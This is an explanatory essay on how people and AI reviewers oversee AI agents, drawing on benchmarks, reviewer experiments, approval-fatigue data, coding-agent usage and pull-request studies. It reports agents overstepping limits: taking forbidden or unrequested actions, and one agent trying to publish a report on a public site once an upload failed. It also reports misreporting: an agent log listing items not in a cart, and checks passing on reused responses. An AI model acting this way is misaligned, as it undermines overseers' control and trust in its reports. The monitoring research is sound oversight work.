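More reasoning may not solve the problem. When models spent more effort on each task, they skipped required actions 30% less often, but took forbidden actions only 10% less often. Sierra saw a similar weakness in the banking test. Many models did what the customer wanted and then did something unrequested, such as filing a fraud dispute after ordering a replacement card.

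A second model may not notice such mistakes unless it knows the rules. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether the agent had handled each workday well, without showing them the checks. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. The models read the two failed advertiser runs 30 times in total and approved them every time. A model that had the checks agreed with human reviewers on 94.7% of the runs they examined. The checker therefore seems to need clear criteria at least as much as the agent does.

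### Compared with a test suite

A coding agent can run a test suite while it works, but a customer support agent can't check its work the way τ-bench does, by comparing the company's database with a correct version. Researchers could create the correct version only by deciding each case in advance, and for a real company's next customer, somebody would have to handle the case to create one. The comparison is therefore a good way to test an agent before launch, but it doesn't give the agent feedback while it serves customers. τ-bench also accepts only one outcome for each case, whereas a software test can accept many different programs.

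Like software tests, the database comparison misses some things, such as how the agent treated the customer. Simulated customers also have no other demands on their time, while a real customer may give up halfway through. If the database is unchanged at that point, it could look as though the agent correctly refused the request.

The test also doesn't cover fraud. The shop's policy accepts a name and postcode as proof of identity, so an agent can follow it perfectly while helping a thief who knows both. The agent would lose no points for this, because the test measures whether it applies the rule.

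Yao and colleagues designed their tasks so that the policy allows only one outcome. The tasks therefore exclude cases the policy doesn't cover, or on which two experienced employees might reasonably disagree. A comparison of databases is least able to grade these cases, yet OpenAI recommends agents for work that needs judgement, such as refund approval.

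## Experiments on people who review agents' work

Some of an agent's work can't be checked against a test suite or a correct database, so a person has to judge it. People can take part at six points, and each exposes different mistakes.

| Point | What a person can catch | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | A missing requirement or limit | Anything that comes up only during the work |
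| Approving a plan | A wrong approach, before it costs anything | Steps that go wrong or depart from the plan |
| Approving an action | A single dangerous command or payment | Harm from several actions that each look harmless |
| Watching the agent work | A wrong turn, early enough to stop it | Whatever happens too fast to read |
| Inspecting the result | Visible faults in the finished work | Damage along the way, and facts the agent never looked for |
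| Taking over an escalated case | A problem that the agent recognised | Every problem that it did not recognise |

The airline agent, for example, cancelled a ticket against the rules. Someone approving the cancellation could have stopped it by looking up the policy. Someone inspecting the result would have found the mistake only after the agent had promised a refund. Someone who handled only escalated cases would never have seen it.

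*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that coding agents give people two things to judge, the code and the actions the agent takes while writing it. Someone who reads a pull request carefully can approve good code without learning that the agent also deleted files elsewhere.

### What a reviewer needs

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four requirements for effective oversight from earlier work. An overseer must have the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. For a company, this means giving reviewers enough information, time and training, and letting them refuse approval without a penalty.

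Refusal is less final with an agent than with most software, because an agent that cannot do something one way tends to look for another. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), this can feel like overreach when the user objected to the action's purpose and not just to the particular step. The alternative can also be worse than what the agent first tried. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check stopped it.

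Reviewers can miss mistakes, so somebody has to measure how many they catch. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Serious harm is usually too rare to count, but a company can plant known errors in an agent's work and see who finds them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend this and suggest that reviewers who miss planted errors should get a break, a different task or more training. They also suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They acknowledge that both methods are workplace surveillance, and managers could misuse the data to rate employees.

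A few planted errors are not enough to measure precisely how often a reviewer catches an agent's mistakes. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

### Three studies of one agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments on people checking an agent. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, does tasks in a web browser. It displays its plan, a description of each action, and screenshots, and it asks for approval before irreversible actions.

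In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the completed attempts, the person and the agent together got one of nine wrong on the pizza task, five of ten on the recipe task, and ten of twelve on the aquarium task.

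The errors were small but changed the answer. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay different prices. In the pizza task, one participant added two side dishes and believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two. Another saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to "just trust it".

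The participants also changed their minds about what they wanted. One noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes but considered that good enough. Others added requirements after seeing part of the result. An agent can hardly meet a success criterion that its user settles only at the end, so during some of this review the participants were still setting their goals.

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A text with citations explained the answer and linked it to screenshots. A specification listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick for each requirement met. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged finished answers, two-thirds of which were wrong.

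| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Each design had its own tasks, so the flowchart may have done worst partly because its tasks were harder. The participants' explanations suggest that it also did worse because a flowchart shows the sequence of steps more clearly than a mistake in one of them. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, or that they might have done the same, but a sensible sequence can still contain a badly executed step.

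The third study compared the existing display with a new one that combined the specification with links to the evidence behind each requirement. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. They gave 35 correct verdicts out of 48 with the existing display and 37 with the new one. The detailed results imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole improvement came from the right answers, two of which they rejected with the existing display and none with the new one.

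The new display did seem to make people faster, since those who found an error took an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. It also seemed to make them more confident when they were wrong. Their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a scale from one to seven. With so few participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the margin of error for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero.

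The green ticks may have contributed to this, because they summarized the agent's own account without independently checking it. A requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly reported meeting it.

Catching 13 of 24 errors would put *d* at 0.54 in the delegation formula, well below the 0.90 in the worked example. Ordinary users might do even worse, because many participants checked an answer by doing the task themselves, and several said they wouldn't do that in daily life. But ordinary users might also do better, because the researchers chose tasks that nobody could check from a single screenshot, and wrong answers had no consequences for the participants.

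### Long coding runs

A coding agent can work for hours and leave a record that nobody has time to read. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could read the record and point users to the decisions worth checking. They tested eight models on three sets of 100 examples, with no human reviewers.

For one set, they changed five behaviours in each of 100 code bases. Every change contradicted the written specification, but the existing tests still passed. For example, a program that was supposed to count only exact matches as correct might also accept answers with a similar meaning. For another set, they removed requirements from the task description and asked the monitor to find behaviour that the description no longer covered.

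The third set came from real coding sessions in which a user objected to something the agent did. The monitors saw only what happened before the objection. The best monitors picked out at least one relevant piece of evidence in 55% of these sessions. Sun and colleagues then used ordinary software to sort each record into groups containing a request, the agent's actions and its reply. With this arrangement, the best result rose to 61%.

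Longer sessions made the task harder. Across three of the models, the average was 67% for the shortest third of sessions and 42% for the longest third. Sorting the record raised the average for the longest third to about 53%.

Sun and colleagues also added the method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in five research tasks. In one, a model's score had improved only because test data had leaked into its training. In another, a check of a web service had passed by reusing stored responses instead of contacting the service. Codex did not mention the problems in these tasks on its own, but it disclosed all five when the review was added.

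The five chosen cases show that the method can work, but they don't show how often it does. The real sessions also include only decisions that users noticed, while an overseer most needs help with those that users overlook. It is also not yet known whether such pointers help people make better decisions. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, linked evidence made participants faster and more confident, but they did not catch more errors.

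### Relying on the machine

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare emergency. Automation researchers use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and *complacency* for the loss of vigilance when a system usually works.

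Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research in which experienced developers assumed code was correct if it passed its tests, and treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* describes another experiment, in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

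Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible harmful feedback loop. Developers often use approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next review even weaker. This is plausible but speculative.

A common objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent as it carries out a plan with many steps. That is true, but they may underestimate how much people can change the way they oversee agents, for instance by reviewing finished work in batches instead of trying to follow every step.

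Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies is the best-known summary of the older experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. This is a demanding comparison, because a pair can fail it while doing far better than the person alone. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a person 70%, and the pair 85%, the pair counts as a failure.

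Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite more recent studies in which people working with an agent did better than the agent alone. That is an easier standard to meet, but participants could also correct the plan, take over the browser or supply missing information, rather than only judge a finished answer. A person may therefore add more by giving the agent information it lacks than by looking for its mistakes.

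### Approving the fiftieth request

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it *approval fatigue* when people stop paying close attention to these requests. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of the requests. That rate alone is little evidence of fatigue, since users would be right to approve 97% if 97% were harmless.

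Anthropic tested people with requests that they should have refused. An outside research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at outside systems. It blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers refused only six commands that it would have allowed, so adding their refusals would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%.

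Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, and there are reasons to expect a smaller difference in real work. The testers risked little because they were not using their own computers or code. Some may have reached 50 requests because they clicked quickly. The 89% covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. But human approval was a very poor safeguard even early in a session, when five out of six people approved a dangerous command.

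Many approval requests also give people too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request did not explain what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval requests in products show only the raw command on one line.

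Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of permission requests. Users may reject a good plan because they prefer another approach, but they evidently read plans before answering, perhaps because plans come less often and describe the work in terms they care about. It seems better to ask users for a few decisions of this kind and leave routine commands to a classifier or a sandbox. Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions when an agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

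### Ten hours of review

Even a tireless reviewer has limited time. If a team's agents produce 40 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, the reviews take ten hours. To finish in an eight-hour day, one person would have to cut each review to 12 minutes and do nothing else.

The usual solution is to review only the doubtful cases, which requires a way to identify them. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. At those rates, reviewing the 40 changes would take about 3.9 hours with the first system and about 3 hours with the second. A team that compares agents only by accuracy would miss this difference.

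### Does required oversight make things worse?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that requiring human review can do harm. Green examined 41 policy documents on governments' use of algorithms, for example to advise judges on whether to release defendants before trial. Most of the research he reviewed suggests that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies require. The policies nevertheless make it acceptable to use a flawed algorithm, because a person seems to be in charge. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

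Green proposes that an agency should first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any planned human review works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Green does not want to leave decisions to the algorithm alone.

Gaube and colleagues defend oversight but accept that people can miss errors or introduce new ones, and that a badly designed arrangement can make someone responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. They propose designing the whole arrangement and assessing its results. Besides the person who can stop an individual decision, they want others to look for patterns over days or weeks and to enforce the rules. In customer support, a manager could read a sample of conversations each week and correct the agent's instructions. Green's criticism applies less to such work because he defines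 human oversight as judgement at the moment of a particular decision.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research as mixed. In some tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they had to choose from a short list of options the system proposed, which supports the defenders' claim that design matters.

The two sides disagree mostly about what to do while the evidence is missing. Green would not allow the algorithm until somebody has shown that the review works, whereas a company can easily appoint a reviewer and promise to measure the results later. For agents, the evidence so far favours testing the review first, as Green proposes. Approval of individual commands was a standard safeguard before Anthropic's experiment found that it stopped about one dangerous command in seven. But the defenders can fairly point out that the experiment exposed the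 weakness and gave the company a reason to change the design.

### Article 14

Under European Union law, developers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it safely. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the result, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

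These rules do not apply yet because the EU postponed them from 2 August 2026. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The postponement became law on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). An agent that only fixes code or handles a shop's refunds would probably not count as high-risk, but one that screened job applicants could.

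Article 14 covers information, skill and authority fairly well, but it doesn't require anyone to show that overseers catch a given share of errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the Act for concentrating on developers, although automation bias also depends on the setting in which people use a system. It adds that a duty to make people aware of a bias is hard to enforce. Awareness may also not be enough, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment might well have known about approval fatigue and clicked "approve" anyway.

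### AI reviewers

The classifier in Claude Code outperformed people at a narrow job, recognising dangerous commands. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues tested AI reviewers on a broader job in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). They had teams of nine agents, one manager and eight programmers, build software. In one task, the software had to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between them.

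To keep costs down, teams tended to let more sepsis cases go undetected than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. Since its gap was the largest in one task and the smallest in the other, using a stronger model does not reliably solve the problem.

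Srinivasan and colleagues then added reviewers in three ways: a separate reviewer for each programmer, programmers who reviewed each other, and a manager who reviewed everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

Putting one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file, worked better. It raised the share of cases caught on the sepsis task by about 26 percentage points on average. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to about 32 points, enough to match a single agent.

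The main reason seems to be that agents in a team kept to their own part of the job. They were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it harmed patients, and to fix the problem if they did discover it. On the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The link was much weaker for the news recommender.

An AI reviewer therefore seems to need much the same things as a human reviewer, especially a view of the whole result and the authority to change it. It doesn't get tired, and it can review 40 changes in less than ten hours. But every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model, so a reviewer built on another developer's model might have caught more.

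## Coding agents in use

Experiments can show what reviewers miss, but not how people supervise agents in their daily work. Most records of everyday use come from coding. For its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as reading a file or running a command) made by its customers' agents. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most.

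The sample counts actions rather than jobs, though, and Anthropic warns that it overrepresents work with many steps. Suppose software accounts for 50% of the actions and customer service for 3%. If a coding job takes 100 actions and a support case takes five, agents handled more support cases than coding jobs. The sample therefore shows that agents take far more actions in software, but not that companies use them there more often. It also covers only agents that run on Anthropic's models.

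About 73% of the calls seemed to have a human in the loop, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Both figures come from Claude, which classified each call from its context. When Anthropic checked the results by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates can also miss oversight, because a person may review the finished work in another system.

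The 0.8% is harder to interpret because it is a share of calls rather than jobs, so irreversible steps could occur in most jobs or in hardly any. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. An agent that makes 99 harmless calls to prepare an email and one call to send it has an irreversible share of 1%, even though every job ends with an action that can't be undone.

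Human involvement was also lower on difficult work, falling from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. People seem to supervise agents least closely on the tasks where mistakes are probably most common.

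### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, which at the time asked permission for each action unless the user switched to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

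Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action, so they can refuse a bad one before it runs and seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, people may lose little protection by giving up individual approvals, since paid testers in the company's later experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

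The same numbers could also reflect declining scrutiny. Experienced users let 91% of turns run without interruption, and in many of those turns they had not approved the actions either. Not every interruption is a correction. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

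Neither reading can be ruled out without knowing how often the agent was wrong. Interrupting 9% of turns would be excellent if 10% contained a serious mistake, and poor if 30% did. Active monitoring is more plausible in software than elsewhere because a developer can ignore the individual steps and still test the code before releasing it. Anthropic makes a similar point and expects this style of supervision to spread more slowly where checking the result takes as much expertise as producing it.

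Most turns give users little to monitor, since the median lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because this growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic attributes it partly to growing trust and more ambitious tasks, and concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. Among the company's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is some evidence that better models need less supervision, although Claude again judged whether the tasks succeeded.

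The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and asked about a vague or incomplete request in 13%. So nearly half of the stops helped settle what the user wanted, which is further evidence that conversation matters in coding. Some of the questions may have been unnecessary, and Anthropic does not know whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

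### Who decides what counts as done

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read the transcripts and listed the meaningful decisions in each. Planning decisions included what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done. Execution decisions included which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

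Deciding what counts as done means setting the success criterion, so people seem to set it most of the time. However, the 70% is an average over all planning decisions, and Anthropic does not give a separate figure for this decision.

Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the code, so it measured *verified success*. A session meets this standard if Claude judges that the user achieved their goal and the transcript contains at least one clear sign of it, such as a passing test suite, a pull request or saved code change that matches the work, or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic left out the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal.

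Claude also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The comparisons below adjust for the kind of work, its subject, its estimated value, the month and whether the user had a software-related job. A session "hit trouble" if it contained clear evidence of a problem, such as a failed test or a frustrated user.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate or above |
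|---|---:|---:|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed with no code written after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not of programming. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they tell the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice when it mishandles a special case at the end of the month. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner. In sessions that changed code, people in software occupations had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. This gap is much smaller than the one between task novices and other users.

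On this evidence, whether a task has a clear success criterion depends partly on who requests it. The same script can have one when an accountant asks for it but not when the person asking doesn't know the rules. Most of the benefit came from having at least intermediate expertise, so the person apparently needs a working knowledge of the subject but not mastery.

Part of the gap may come from how expertise and success were measured, though. Claude judged expertise partly by what the user asked the agent to verify. Someone who tells the agent to run the tests is therefore more likely to be rated an expert, and also more likely to leave a passing test in the transcript. People who know the subject still do better on partial success, which avoids most of this problem because it doesn't require hard evidence. But the same model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, so the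 size of the effect is uncertain.

The term "verified" is also too strong for the definition. In METR's study, project maintainers rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, and a user can thank the agent before finding the bug. Managers had the highest rate of verified success of any large occupational group, perhaps because they direct agents well or, as Anthropic notes, because they are more likely to say when they get what they asked for. A session can also succeed without leaving any of the required signs, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean that the other 70% failed.

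Over the seven months, fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%. Operating software, which includes deploying and running it, rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. A test suite is little help in judging a written report, and a bad deployment can affect users before anyone reverses it. People were therefore using a coding agent for more work that meets the conditions less well. Their success rates rose over the same period, at least in sessions that produced code.

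### Watching a training run and writing serving code

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for agents doing different kinds of work inside the company. Agents monitoring training runs for problems succeeded without human help an estimated 79% of the time between August 1 and October 18, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The estimate for the same period was 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) describes the other 75% of these coding tasks as failures, but agents may have completed some of them with help.

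Differences in how easily the work can be checked probably don't explain much of this gap. A training run produces a steady stream of measurements that an agent can compare with what it expects, but serving code has good checks too. Engineers can measure how fast it runs and whether the model still gives the right outputs.

*OpenAI Built a 'Performance Factory' Where Codex Agents Fix ChatGPT Slowdowns* (Faisal, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses agents to investigate slowdowns in ChatGPT. After an alert, an agent looks for the cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer reviews. Once the fix is live, another agent checks whether performance has returned to its baseline. This success criterion is unusually clear, yet agents had found only 600 root causes in 1,700 investigations, or about 35%. This isn't quite a success rate, because some alerts may not have had a cause worth finding. In its own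 account, OpenAI calls fixing the slowdown "the hard part". An agent can use the baseline to check whether a fix worked, but it still has to work out what to change.

Monitoring may also score well simply because most runs are healthy. If nothing is wrong in three out of four checks, an agent that always reports a healthy run will be right 75% of the time. A company would care much more about the share of real problems the agent catches, which an overall success rate can hide.

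Isolating the effect of checkability would require comparing tasks that are equally difficult but not equally easy to check. OpenAI's figures don't separate the two. In October, agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures also depend on what researchers choose to delegate, which OpenAI cautions may have changed. They would overstate the models' improvement if researchers had learned to pick suitable tasks, and understate it if researchers had become more ambitious.

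In OpenAI's earlier report, from September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention, according to The Rundown AI. If those tasks would otherwise have failed, human intervention more than doubled the number of long tasks that succeeded. The report's charts also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Hard-to-judge tasks are the most likely to have uncertain outcomes, so the success rates mostly describe tasks where someone could tell whether the agent had succeeded.

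### Do developers work faster?

An agent can complete many tasks without saving anyone time. In early 2025, when AI tools were much weaker, METR ran a trial of whether they sped up experienced developers. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. On those tasks, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers had expected it to speed them up.

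That result is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment that began in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original developers took an estimated 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect on completion time. For the original developers, the margin of error runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

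METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it.

Leaving out a few tasks of that kind could greatly change the measured saving. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand and 6% less with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. An experiment that includes only the first nine would measure a saving of 6%. Across all ten, total time falls by about half, from 38 hours to about 19.

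Other problems made the results harder to interpret. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they had trouble reporting how long a task had taken. Others said AI had changed which tasks they attempted, or how much testing and documentation they produced. METR believes developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but cannot say by how much.

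Developers in the experiment seemed to have some ability to recognise tasks that suit AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), estimated a time saving of 6% over all tasks and 12% on those that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. They made these predictions before they knew whether they could use AI. The analysis doesn't show whether they relied on clear criteria, good tests or something else.

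### Pull requests in public projects

METR noted that by early 2026, Claude Code was writing about 4% of the code changes on GitHub. Public projects keep a record of each pull request, so researchers can track what happens to agents' code. Many of their studies use AIDev, a large collection of agents' pull requests from 2025, so the results mostly describe models that are at least a year old.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) started with 11,048 closed pull requests by agents in well-known projects. Maintainers had merged 61% of them. The rate varies with the agent and the project. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) divided each project's history into quarters and found a rate of 68.2% in the best quarter. Claude had the highest acceptance rate of the agents in that study, even though people tended to use it in larger and more complex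 projects.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that maintainers accept pull requests from humans more often than those from agents. In the fairest comparison, among people who submitted both kinds to the same project, maintainers still merged the changes made with Claude Code less often than the ones people wrote themselves. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the code, because developers may give agents different tasks from the ones they keep.

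Rejection is also a noisy measure of failure. In one hand-labelled set of rejected pull requests, the most common reasons were that reviewers had abandoned the change, that it duplicated an existing one, or that it failed to build or pass its tests. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in which only 35.7% of rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent. If that share also held for the 11,048 pull requests, maintainers would have rejected about 14% of them because of clear agent failures, out of the 39% they rejected overall.

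Another study was less encouraging, finding that faulty behaviour was the main reason for rejection. But it considered only rejected pull requests with review comments, and most rejected pull requests had no comments on specific lines of code. Reviewers are presumably more likely to comment when they have found a definite fault. A rejection without comments gives the agent almost no useful feedback, because the developer learns that the maintainers didn't want the change but not what would have made it acceptable.

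Many changes get little visible review even when maintainers accept them. One of the studies cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* found no record of a human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, only 11% lacked any human comment. The figures may differ because the studies chose different projects, or because some maintainers comment without filing a formal review. A person can also read a change and merge it without writing anything.

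*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in projects that merge some work without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged unreviewed, compared with 41% of changes that reorganise existing code and 25% of bug fixes. For human work, the share ranged only from 8% to 14%. The paper concludes that projects choose what to review based on perceived risk, and that review of agents' work is becoming more common.

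Reviewing tests may be one of the more valuable kinds of review because tests are also the success criterion for later work. If an agent writes a test that accepts a wrong result and nobody reads it, every later agent that relies on the test can make the same mistake and report success. Yet maintainers skip this review most often, which looks sensible because a bad test doesn't break the product by itself.

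*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) describes long queues, uneven workloads and delays in projects with limited time for review. Agents now add their changes to the same queues. The paper investigates whether information available at submission can predict which changes maintainers will accept and how much effort each change will take to review. Good predictions would let maintainers review promising changes first, but might also lead them to ignore unusual ones.

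A company that controls both the agents and the review can reorganise the work instead. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports on a talk by Brian Yang of OpenAI, whose team built ChatGPT's advertising product in six weeks without any human-written code. The team used several layers of tests, kept the agents in sandboxes and reviewed pull requests in batches. Yang said the problems still included sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents, and he advised other companies to adopt agents gradually. His team had unusually good access to the models and people who understand them, so its pace may be hard to copy.

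Some defects get past review. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a study of problems that agents introduced and that static analysis, which examines code without running it, could detect. At the time of the study, 22.7% of these problems were still in the latest version of the project. Many such problems are minor, and without a figure for human code it is hard to say whether agents leave more of them behind. When one agent's pull request explicitly refers to another's, it is correcting something more than half the time. Agents are evidently making some of the repairs themselves, but only after the first change has reached the project.

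## Customer support agents in use

Most published figures on support agents come from the companies that sell or run them, because support conversations stay inside companies, unlike the public pull requests that coding agents leave. The usual figure is the resolution rate, the share of conversations that an agent resolves, but companies count resolutions in at least three ways.

### Counting resolutions

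The strictest way to count resolved conversations includes only those where the customer confirms that the answer helped. A looser method also includes those where the customer got an answer and left without asking for more. The loosest includes every conversation that no human agent had to join. Anthropic's guide to support agents recommends aiming for 70% to 80% on a version of this measure called the deflection rate, which includes only enquiries the agent handled "successfully", so someone still has to define success.

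Suppose an agent has 100 conversations that end as follows.

| How the conversation ended | Conversations | Problems the agent really solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Customer confirmed that the answer helped | 30 | 28 |
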